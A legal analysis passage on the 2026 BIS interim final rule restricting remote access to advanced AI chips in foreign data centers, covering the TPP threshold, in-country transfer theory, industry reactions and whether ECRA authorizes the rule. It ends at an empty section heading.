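BIS based its remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on the term "in-country transfer". The rule is an interim final rule, so companies had to obey it from its publication on 19 November 2026, although BIS accepted comments until 19 January 2027.

Section 744.24, a new section of the EAR, requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that do a large amount of business with restricted-country companies. If a data center starts doing such business later, BIS treats it as having transferred the chips it already has. BIS did not forbid foreign data centers to rent out computing power.

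### What section 744.24 covers

A company needs a license under section 744.24 if all of the following are true:

- It exports, reexports or transfers in-country an advanced chip, a server that contains one, or related software or technology.
- The item is going to a data center in any foreign country.
- That data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies.
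- The company has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The rule covers items in categories 3A090 and 4A090 and the related ".z" paragraphs, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It excludes only paragraph 3A090.c, which covers the fast memory that sits beside a processor, so it applies to the mid-range chips in 3A090.b as well as the H100.

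National Law Review points out that the section does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A company in Shenzhen can therefore still rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without BIS's permission, though it may need permission to rent the same chips in Malaysia.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and 758 come to 12,000,656. The 758th chip crosses the line. Newer chips reach it sooner, as National Law Review's figures show:

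| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

TPP measures how fast a chip can work, so the threshold, read literally, does not depend on the length of the rental. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year gets about three times as much computing as one that rents a thousand for three months, but only the shorter rental needs a license.

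It is also unclear whether a data center must add up the computing power it provides to all its restricted customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese retailers each rent 400 H100s, giving them about 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. BIS's preamble, the explanation that comes before the legal text, refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which favors counting the retailers separately. But BIS is concerned with the total computing power that reaches restricted countries, which favors adding them up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve the question.

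BIS did address operators dividing chips between buildings to stay under the threshold. It counts sites as one if they are "linked data centers", meaning that a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two sites with 500 H100s each would together exceed the threshold if the operator ran them as a single pool for a Chinese customer, but each would be under it if they had no such link.

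The words "to or for" extend the control to customers' customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble covers a data center that rents to a company from an unrestricted country if that company trains models for a company from a restricted country, helps it train them, or provides models to it. So if a Japanese start-up rented a thousand H100s in Malaysia and sold the resulting model to a bank in Shanghai, the data center could fall under section 744.24.

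The threshold applies to what the data center provides, not to the size of the shipment, so a license may be necessary to send even a single server to a site that is already over it. Read literally, the rule applies even if the new server is for other customers. A large cloud company that rented 758 of its 100,000 H100s to Chinese companies would then need a license for every advanced chip it added to that site, which would give it a strong reason to turn the Chinese companies away.

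### What chip sellers must find out

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, which includes awareness of a high probability, but BIS went further in a note to section 744.24. An exporter who wants to show that it lacked knowledge "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how the foreign data center checks its customers. These checks must cover whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from getting around the rule with "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

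Suppose a dealer wants to sell 800 H100s to a data center in Japan, where the chips themselves need no license. The dealer now has to ask how the data center screens its customers. If the data center refuses to answer, perhaps because its contracts are confidential, the refusal is a red flag. BIS will presume that the dealer has knowledge of a forbidden use unless the dealer resolves it before shipping. In practice, the dealer must get the information, apply for a license or give up the sale.

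If the answers are satisfactory, the dealer can ship without a license but must notify the buyer. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must explain that exceeding the threshold later will require a license and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must get it. BIS can also tell a specific company that it needs a license for specific items.

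A server maker cannot avoid these duties by putting American chips into a foreign product. Under the *de minimis* rule, American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value usually do not make it subject to the EAR. BIS made that rule unavailable to anyone who knows that the product will go to a forbidden use.

The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 did not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers. Through section 744.24, BIS gets similar checks from Malaysian or Japanese companies without regulating their customer records directly, because data center operators that do not share their checks will have trouble buying chips.

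### How a rental becomes a transfer

Renting remote access to chips does not look like an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, so BIS first defined a forbidden end use, which is use in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted-country companies. ECRA treats a change of end use within one foreign country as an in-country transfer, so BIS concludes that a data center transfers its chips when it switches them from a permitted end use to the forbidden one.

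Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a license may be necessary even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. Whoever has the chips is responsible for getting the license, even if that company took no part in the original export. BIS applied the same idea in May 2025 to AI training linked to weapons or military intelligence, and the new rule extends it to ordinary commercial work.

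BIS based its position on the change in end use, not on the addition of a new end user, so not every new cloud contract counts as a transfer. A data center can gain and lose small Chinese customers every week without needing a license.

The drawback for BIS is that whether a transfer has taken place depends on a number it chose. Going from 100 rented H100s to 757 is not a move to a forbidden end use, but going from 757 to 758 is, even though the data center does the same thing for the same customers. BIS could answer that both increases are changes of end use and that Congress told it to require licenses only "as appropriate".

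In the preamble, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies already needed a license to send advanced chips to a restricted-country company anywhere in the world, and BIS presents the rule as applying the same restriction to remote use of those chips. It adds that access to this much computing power could help such companies train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. BIS cites no section of ECRA in the rule's summary or opening description of the changes. When it amends the EAR, it normally cites the statute as a whole as its authority.

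The phrase "logical extension" fits the rule's purpose, because a Chinese military laboratory's use of an H100 is about equally dangerous wherever the chip is. It fits the conduct the rule regulates less well, because the older control mostly covered the supply of hardware, while Jones Day describes the new one as requiring licenses "based on services provided through the use of items". WilmerHale likewise thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority under ECRA, since it would be regulating a service that foreigners provide.

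### The Malaysian chips under the new rule

The thousand H100s in Malaysia have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, almost a third above the threshold. If the Malaysian company rents all of them to the company in Shenzhen for the first time after 19 November 2026, it makes an in-country transfer and needs a license. This applies even though the chips arrived lawfully in 2024, the original seller knew of no Chinese customer, and the Malaysian company has never dealt with BIS. BIS will consider applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the section allows no license exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise.

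The company could avoid the requirement by renting no more than 757 of the chips to restricted-country customers. It could also rent all of them to customers with no connection to a restricted country, but it would have to find out who those customers were working for.

A rental that ended before 19 November is outside section 744.24. One that was running on that date falls under paragraph (b)(3), which gives data centers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that a data center must have the license by then and that applying for one is not enough. The data center therefore depends on BIS deciding in time.

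Paragraph (b)(3) has other problems. It applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume of compute power", which the paragraph does not expressly define, though the natural reading is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A data center that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". That sounds like a threat to cut off its supply of chips, not a declaration that it is breaking the law. The rule may be worded this way because an existing rental is hard to fit into the definition of a transfer. If the Malaysian company was already serving the Shenzhen company before the rule took effect and carries on, neither the end use nor the end user has changed since then.

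The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems". BIS defines these as tools that companies exclusively design and use "to rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content to users", based on information such as past behavior and purchases. A typical example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. BIS reasons that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The data center's computing power must go exclusively to such a system, and anyone relying on the exception must file a report with BIS.

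A Chinese retailer that trains software to rank products for each shopper would probably qualify. Its shopping assistant might not if it is a chatbot that also answers questions and handles complaints, because it would then do more than rank, filter or suggest. A retailer that ran a recommender during the day and trained a general language model on the same chips at night would clearly lose the exception. The Malaysian company may be unable to tell whether a customer qualifies, since a provider of raw computing power often cannot see what its customers are running.

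### BIS's claim that many rentals were already unlawful

Besides adding section 744.24, BIS reinterpreted its November 2023 control on restricted-country companies. That control, in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, "for an entity" of this kind.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) explains that companies were unsure whether the license requirement for the most powerful chips still applied once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to section 742.6. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), reasoning that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions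 about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

BIS's concession to data centers that already had such chips applied only to "bona fide operators" who were otherwise complying with the EAR, and only "until further notice from BIS". BIS addressed the sale of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and did not mention renting to Chinese customers. The criticism that followed was also about sales. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, blamed the administration for potentially letting the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*.

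In the November preamble, BIS gave the words "for an entity" a much wider meaning. It wrote that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments whose recipient or end user is a restricted-country company. In its view, the control also covers shipments on behalf of such a company, such as when the company was the real purchaser or the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center. BIS defined "primary" as using more than 50 percent of the total computing power. It advised companies that had violated the requirement to report their violations to BIS in a voluntary self-disclosure, which can reduce the penalty.

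A majority test and a fixed threshold give different results:

| Data center | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Share of the data center | TPP rented | Over the 50 percent test (section 744.23)? | Over the new threshold (section 744.24)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 | 60 percent | 949,920 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 percent | 15,832,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 10 percent | 15,832,000 | No | Yes |

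The control with the majority test can therefore apply to a very small data center, while the new threshold covers large customers of very large data centers. The recommender exception is part of section 744.24, so it does not obviously protect a retailer that takes most of a data center's capacity.

Even on BIS's account, the original sale in the Malaysian example was lawful, because the seller knew of no Chinese customer. But the Malaysian company may have made an unlicensed transfer in 2025, when it rented out all its chips, if BIS is right that a change of end use or end user is a transfer and that a transfer "for" a Chinese company includes giving it most of a data center's computing power.

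Few people seem to have read the 2023 control this way. BIS was still asking for comments on IaaS when it issued the control, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). Companies from restricted countries could rent capacity in Southeast Asia before the new rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). National Law Review mocks BIS for announcing that a prohibition nobody had noticed had existed all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

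BIS's reading has some basis in the wording. A person can buy something "for" somebody who never takes possession of it, and a data center built to serve one Chinese company could fairly count as built for that company. The reading is strongest where a Chinese company finds a local partner to buy chips that only the Chinese company will use. It is much weaker for an independent provider whose largest customer is Chinese. The phrase "for an entity" does not suggest a 50 percent threshold.

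Nvidia was using a similar figure shortly before the rule appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, it told data center operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. This shows what a major supplier believed in November 2026, but it doesn't show what companies understood in 2023.

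Companies that served Chinese customers now have to decide whether to disclose. Disclosure may earn leniency, but it gives BIS the facts of a case it might otherwise never bring, and the company may seem to accept an interpretation it could have disputed. A company that stays silent risks BIS finding out anyway. The government has five years to bring a case, so transactions from late 2023 remain open to enforcement until late 2028. The May 2026 concession offers limited reassurance because BIS restricted it to operators whose other activities were consistent with the EAR. If BIS brought a case, companies would argue that they had no fair notice of the 50 percent test.

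### Licenses for five countries

Under section 742.6 of the EAR, companies now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has its own new license requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

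The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must then send BIS a monthly report that lists the parties, the products, their TPP, the quantity and the destination. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license under section 742.6, but it needs one under section 744.24 if it will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese customers there.

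If the Malaysian company wanted a second batch of a thousand H100s today, its supplier would have to apply for a license even if all the customers were Malaysian. BIS would consider the effect on national security, how well Malaysia's own export controls work and how closely Malaysia cooperates with American enforcement. It could then attach conditions on remote use to the license.

The five-country requirement also shows why BIS needed to limit its reading of in-country transfer. Any transfer of an advanced chip within Malaysia now requires a license, with no threshold. If every new remote customer counted as a new end user, a Malaysian-owned data center would need BIS's permission each time it signed up a local university.

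BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It listed possible consequences, such as import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, and Entity List designations for the foreigners involved. Import restrictions are not export controls, and BIS's summary of the rule does not name a statute that would support them. Under the Supreme Court's tariff decision, the President cannot use IEEPA to impose a punitive tariff on such a country, but he could still use it to block some of its goods if he declared a suitable emergency.

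In the rest of the rule, BIS made it harder for companies in restricted countries and the five new ones to design their own chips and have them made abroad. The rule therefore deals with three ways a Chinese company can get computing power: renting it, obtaining smuggled chips, and having its own chips made.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS issued the rule under its own name, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The preamble also names them as the drafters, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

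The disagreement was partly public. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented out computing power to Chinese customers. American authorities were investigating whether it had diverted chips to China, which it denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, four days before the rule became public, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

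Who wrote the rule matters legally because Congress assigned the Commerce Secretary the tasks in section 4813 of ECRA, including requiring licenses. Other departments often help write export rules, and Congress gave the powers in section 4812 to the President, who can direct his own officials. But agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. If Commerce did not exercise its own judgment, a court might also have less reason to respect the rule as the work of an expert agency.

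### Reactions

China objected to the rule's reach as well as to its effect on trade. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". By "long-arm jurisdiction" he meant that the United States was applying its law to dealings between China and third countries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The timing was delicate because Trump was about to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

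The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centers abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. On 17 November, shares of the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 percent at their lowest, while those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors evidently expected Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips.

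John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the rule would close loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticized the Commerce Department for doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, attributed the rule's timing to the controversy over Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

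Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies had been trying to secure capacity in foreign data centers before a rule arrived. Contracts they signed then may now depend on the 90-day paragraph.

Singapore's government said it was studying the details and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for its companies, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*. Morrison Foerster advised companies to send BIS comments on the threshold and on how to add up computing power across sites. BIS can still change both, but the comment period closes only 29 days before existing data centers must have their licenses.

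## Whether ECRA supports the November 2026 rule

ECRA supports some parts of the remote access rule much better than others. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) distinguishes the new controls on shipping chips from the restrictions on using chips that are already abroad. BIS routinely controls shipments, but to restrict the use of chips already abroad, it has to persuade a court that a data center can transfer a chip without moving it or giving it to anyone.

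The law firm WilmerHale sees "a lack of clarity" about whether BIS has the statutory authority "to impose all aspects of this rule". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) is milder, concluding that BIS "materially narrows" its old position on cloud services but does not entirely upend it. No scholar or law firm appears to have published a full defense of BIS's authority by early December 2026, and BIS's own defense is brief, so the case for the rule has to come mostly from ECRA's text.

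### The case for the rule

An H100 is a controlled item, and ECRA lets BIS control in-country transfers of items by foreign companies as well as American ones. Congress defined "export" and "reexport" with words that describe movement, such as "shipment", "sending" and "taking", but defined an in-country transfer as "a change in the end-use or end user of the item". The Malaysian company may therefore have transferred its chips without moving them.

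A change of end use is also enough by itself, so it need not matter that the Malaysian company still operates the chips. Suppose a factory in Malaysia buys an American machine tool to make farm equipment and later uses it to make missile parts. The factory still owns the machine and is its only user. This is surely the kind of change Congress had in mind, but the law would not cover it if a court required a handover.

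BIS was restricting end uses long before ECRA. BIS (2008) standardized the wording of these controls and clarified that a company had to stop an export, reexport or "transfer (in-country)" already in transit if BIS told the company it needed a license. At the time, the EAR described an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. In 2016 BIS redefined it as a change in end use or end user, partly to remove doubt that such a change counted as a transfer. Congress used nearly the same words in ECRA two years later. BIS wrote all three advisory opinions on cloud services before 2016, so they are poor evidence of what the newer definition means.

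ECRA's restrictions differ from those in earlier statutes on in-country transfers, although Export Law Blog argues that they match. Under the old export statute, the President's foreign policy power covered "the exportation of any goods, technology, or other information" (U.S. Code, *Foreign policy controls*, 2016). That statute counted some transfers abroad as exports, but only when somebody knew or intended that the goods would go on to an unauthorized recipient.

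Two other provisions of ECRA help BIS. Under 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(4), the Secretary must restrict in-country transfers of controlled items to "any foreign person or end-use" on the Secretary's list of threats, so Congress evidently thought an item could be transferred to a use as well as to a person. Section 4812(c) adds that controls apply "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", including whether a transfer is contractual or voluntary. BIS can therefore control a rental that changes a chip's end use as it would control a sale.

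BIS has also defined an end use by computing power before. Since October 2022 it has required licenses for certain items destined for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion 64-bit calculations per second) within a certain physical volume.

BIS can also cite the catch-all in section 4813(a)(16) and the offense of intentional evasion. According to its press release, BIS wants to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". A control that applied only on the day of shipment would be easy to evade, because a data center could take delivery of its chips before it had any Chinese customers and sign up Chinese customers the next day.

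### The case against

The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. The customer in Shenzhen never receives an H100, so the Malaysian company remains the end user. BIS therefore relied on a change of end use rather than a change of end user.

But the use may not have changed either. Before and after the Chinese customer arrives, the Malaysian company uses its chips to sell computing power to companies that train AI models, whereas the factory in the earlier example started making something different. BIS's definition of the forbidden end use describes the customers, by where they have their headquarters and how much computing power they rent. A Malaysian bank and a Chinese bank could train almost identical fraud-detection models on the same chips. Congress listed "end-use" and "end user" separately, and a challenger can argue that BIS relabeled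 a change of customer as a change of use because the customer does not qualify as an end user.

BIS can answer that people often describe a use by who benefits from it. In ordinary speech, a truck that switches from delivering flour to bakeries to delivering it to an army has a new use. BIS's older control on military-intelligence uses also depends on whose intelligence service benefits. This answer is persuasive when the customer's own work poses the danger, but less so for a Chinese retailer's shopping assistant, which the rule can also cover.

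A judge would probably want to know the limits of such a power. If serving a restricted-country company can be an end use, BIS could apparently require a license for a Malaysian machine shop to fill a Chinese carmaker's orders on a controlled American machine tool, or for a laboratory to run tests for such a company on controlled instruments.

ECRA does contain some limits. The Secretary may list end uses that are a threat under the policy in section 4811(2)(A), which names weapons proliferation, terrorism, serious interference with critical infrastructure, and military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies. Under section 4811(11), BIS may use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Those objectives include coordination with allies and American competitiveness. Hardly any control could serve all of them, so a court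 is unlikely to apply that requirement literally.

In the preamble, BIS bases its finding on what this much computing power could do for a military, so the finding applies equally to a retailer and a weapons laboratory. A challenger could object that Congress asked BIS to identify threatening uses, not uses of equipment that could also serve a threatening purpose. But BIS has always controlled products because of their potential military use, since a civilian buyer's chips are useful to an army too.

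The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) suggests that the limit in section 4811(2)(A) is also looser than its wording implies. In 2020 Commerce put Changji, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List after concluding that it used forced labor. Section 4811(2)(A) does not mention forced labor, though another part of the policy statement mentions human rights. The trial court denied Changji a preliminary injunction, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends EAR to Include Human Rights Protection* (2023) reads the decision as confirming that BIS may list companies on human rights grounds because ECRA includes human rights among its foreign policy objectives.

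The decision is the best precedent for reading BIS's powers broadly, but the court considered only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded them. The listing also restricted ordinary shipments to Changji. The case therefore helps BIS defend its reasons for restricting a transaction, but it gives little support for treating a rental as a transaction BIS may restrict.

BIS's practice in a similar case weakens its position. In 2020 it wanted to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei on American equipment. Like the Malaysian data center, the factories were using lawfully acquired machines to serve a Chinese customer. BIS claimed jurisdiction over the finished chips and required a license to ship them, rather than arguing that the factories had transferred their machines to a new end use. When a company rents out computing power, the only product BIS could control this way is the trained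 model, and BIS has repealed its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight notes.

Opponents can also argue that the rule really targets a service that foreign companies provide. If a court agrees, BIS cannot rely on its power over items to defend the rule.

### New shipments to data centers

BIS has strong legal authority to require a license for sending chips to a data center based on the customers that the data center serves or plans to serve. If a dealer sells 800 H100s to a data center in Japan, the sale is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer on any reading of ECRA. Congress let the Secretary decide which of these need a license, so BIS does not have to rely on an implied power, and the likely users of a chip are an obvious reason to require a license.

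The same goes for the license requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries, which depends only on where the chips are going.

BIS also has good authority for the checks it expects sellers to make. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813, the Secretary must require "measures for compliance" and obtain necessary information from American and foreign persons. BIS presumes that a seller knows of a forbidden use if the data center will not answer questions. This presumption is harsh, but the seller can overcome it, and it concerns how BIS proves a violation, not what BIS may control.

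The legal case for this part of the rule is weakest when a large cloud company already over the threshold needs a license for one more server, even one meant for its Malaysian customers. BIS can reply that a data center usually runs its machines as a pool, so a new server for local customers frees older ones for Chinese customers. A court would probably accept that argument.

### Chips that change use after they arrive

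Suppose the Malaysian company rents its thousand H100s to the company in Shenzhen for the first time in December 2026. BIS can require a license only if the new rental changes the end use of the chips. The text slightly favors BIS, because the definition includes end use, covers foreign companies and does not require the chips to move. But the chips do the same work as before, and BIS had never applied the definition to ordinary commercial computing.

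The result could depend on the customer. If the Malaysian company replaces a local retailer with a Chinese military contractor, it has changed the end use of its chips on almost any view, but that is much less clear if the new customer is a Chinese retailer. As in the ghost gun case, a challenge to all of section 744.24 could fail because BIS may lawfully apply it to some customers, so a data center that served only ordinary retailers would do better to challenge the rule as applied to itself.

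If a court decided that a new remote customer is not a new end use, BIS could still claim implied power. The test from the earlier cases first requires that the rule not contradict the statute's text. That would be a serious obstacle, because Congress defined what an in-country transfer "means". Treating something else as a transfer would resemble ATF's attempt to classify bump stocks as machine guns. BIS would have to stop calling the rental a transfer and defend the license requirement as an additional measure under paragraph (16).

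Paragraph (16) is broader than its predecessor because it covers "any other action", whereas the old export statute, as reproduced in the U.S. Code (2014), let the President and the Secretary issue "such regulations as are necessary". But both provisions include the word "necessary".

Since Congress did not tell BIS to make rules against evasion, BIS would also have to show that its stated power would be largely ineffective without control over rentals. It has a good argument for chips that leave the seller after 19 November 2026. BIS now considers a data center's customers when it decides whether to license a shipment, and that review serves no purpose if the data center can change its customers after delivery.

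The argument is weaker for the chips that went to Malaysia in 2024. The seller needed no license, so BIS made no decision that a later rental could undo. BIS would have to argue that rentals defeat its general ban on selling chips to restricted-country companies. The Institute for Progress estimated that rentals abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power. This shows substantial damage to the ban, but not that the ban would largely fail, because China would still have had much less computing power than it could have bought without the controls. A court that rejected BIS's reading of "end-use" would therefore probably reject the fallback argument for these older chips.

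### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

The 90-day duty on existing data centers in section 744.24(b)(3) has the least support in ECRA of any binding part of the rule. An in-country transfer requires a "change", and a rental that continues as before does not involve one. BIS might argue that the use changed when it became forbidden on 19 November 2026, but only the regulations changed that day.

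WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that these licenses would lift. BIS could cite ECRA's ban on using an item with knowledge of a violation connected with it, but that ban applies only if there has been a violation, which suggests that Congress did not mean to prohibit people from continuing to use an item they acquired lawfully. Paragraph (16) is unlikely to supply that prohibition, because BIS would be removing the word "change" from the definition.

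BIS has a sounder legal basis for the future export restrictions it threatens. It can refuse licenses for new chips to a data center that ignores the deadline, or require licenses for shipments that did not need them before. It could also consider adding the operator to the Entity List. These measures all restrict new shipments, which ECRA plainly lets BIS do. Section 744.24(b)(3) is therefore defensible as a warning about future supply but not as a ban on existing rentals.

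In practice the warning may be enough, because few data centers can do without new chips for long. The protection for existing rentals would also be temporary. If the Shenzhen company's contract ended and the chips went to Malaysian customers for six months, a later rental to the Shenzhen company would count as a new change under BIS's theory.

### BIS's reading of its 2023 control

BIS claims that the 2023 control always covered some rentals. ECRA allowed BIS in 2023 to require a license for shipments to a data center that a Chinese company would mostly use remotely, but it is unclear whether BIS did so when it required licenses for shipments "for an entity" from a restricted country.

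Law firms have not readily accepted BIS's reading that American export controls already barred such remote access before the new rule. Holland & Knight puts "clarification" in quotation marks when describing this reading. Wiley writes that the controls did not bar such access, and Jones Day describes the rule as closing a gap.

BIS's conduct in May 2025 also counts against reading the 2023 control as already requiring a license whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS's policy statement on AI training treated supplying chips for Chinese companies' training runs as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS would have had an obvious reason to mention such a license requirement, but it does not appear to have done so.

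The November rule itself is hard to reconcile with this reading. According to the preamble, a data center that rented all of its thousand H100s to a Chinese company in 2024 has probably been violating the 2023 control. But section 744.24(b)(3) gives the same data center 90 days to get a license "to continue providing these services", which is odd if the services were already illegal.

Courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court limited this to cases where the regulation is truly ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's fair and considered judgment. A court may also refuse to defer if the reading would unfairly surprise people. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Labor Department argued that drug companies owed overtime pay to their sales representatives. The Court did not defer to that reading,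 partly because the department had not challenged the industry's practice for decades and its new position could have created huge liability for past conduct. The companies that rented chips to Chinese customers relied on a much shorter period of inaction, about three years, but they also had BIS's published letters.

BIS can therefore apply its reading to future shipments with little legal risk, though section 744.24 already covers most of the important ones. It would struggle to use the 50 percent test to punish a rental from 2024 or 2025, because the test was not in the regulation. BIS would also have to show that the rental was an in-country transfer, which means winning the argument about end use.

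### Threatened import restrictions

ECRA gives BIS no power to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. A shipment of Malaysian furniture to California is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Paragraph (16) does not provide the power either, because such imports are outside the statute, just as the use of television sets after a broadcast was outside the FCC's statute.

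Congress has dealt with imports separately in export control law. When it repealed most of the old export statute in 2018, it kept sections 4611 to 4613 of Title 50, which allow bans on imports from foreign persons for specific misconduct, such as helping to spread missiles or chemical weapons. These sections do not authorize penalties against a whole country for being slow to police its data centers.

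The threat only describes what the government will consider, so nobody has to obey it yet. Carrying it out would require authority from another statute, such as IEEPA. The other consequences BIS listed, such as new license requirements for chips and Entity List designations, are ordinary uses of ECRA.

### Whether the rule raises a major question

A challenger could argue that BIS needs clear authorization from Congress because so much money is at stake. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting 670,000 H100s, which would be worth about $20 billion at roughly $30,000 per chip. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court found a federal ban on evictions significant enough to need clear authorization, using a figure of nearly $50 billion as a proxy for its economic impact. The $20 billion figure is smaller but not trivial, and it leaves out the cost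 to data centers that must now investigate their customers. The student loan plan and the tariffs involved far more money than either.

BIS once supported a bill to give it this power and now says it already has that power. This change helps the challenger more than the amount of money at stake does, because courts applying the major questions doctrine have often been suspicious when an agency claims to have found a new power in an old statute. BIS also claims a broader power than it now uses. The rule covers only large rentals by companies from restricted countries, but BIS's reading of "end-use" could support controls on many other foreign services that use American equipment.

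BIS has some good answers. ECRA is a recent statute about sensitive technology, and Congress created its licensing system to make judgments such as whether a chip could help a foreign military. The EPA, by contrast, had admitted that it lacked the expertise to plan the electricity supply. In-country transfer also appears throughout ECRA as one of the three activities it controls, so BIS did not find its power in an obscure clause.

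These considerations matter mainly for chips already abroad. Requiring a license for a new shipment to a data center is too close to BIS's traditional work to be a major question, even if the license depends on the data center's customers. The duty on existing data centers is the most novel claim of power, but a court could reject it based on the word "change," without needing the major questions doctrine.

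Judging by the tariff opinions, perhaps three Justices would require clear authorization from Congress, and they could reasonably find the phrase "change in the end-use" too general to cover commercial cloud contracts. But most of the Justices would decide the case on the phrase's ordinary meaning, where BIS has a modestly stronger argument.

### A rule written outside Commerce

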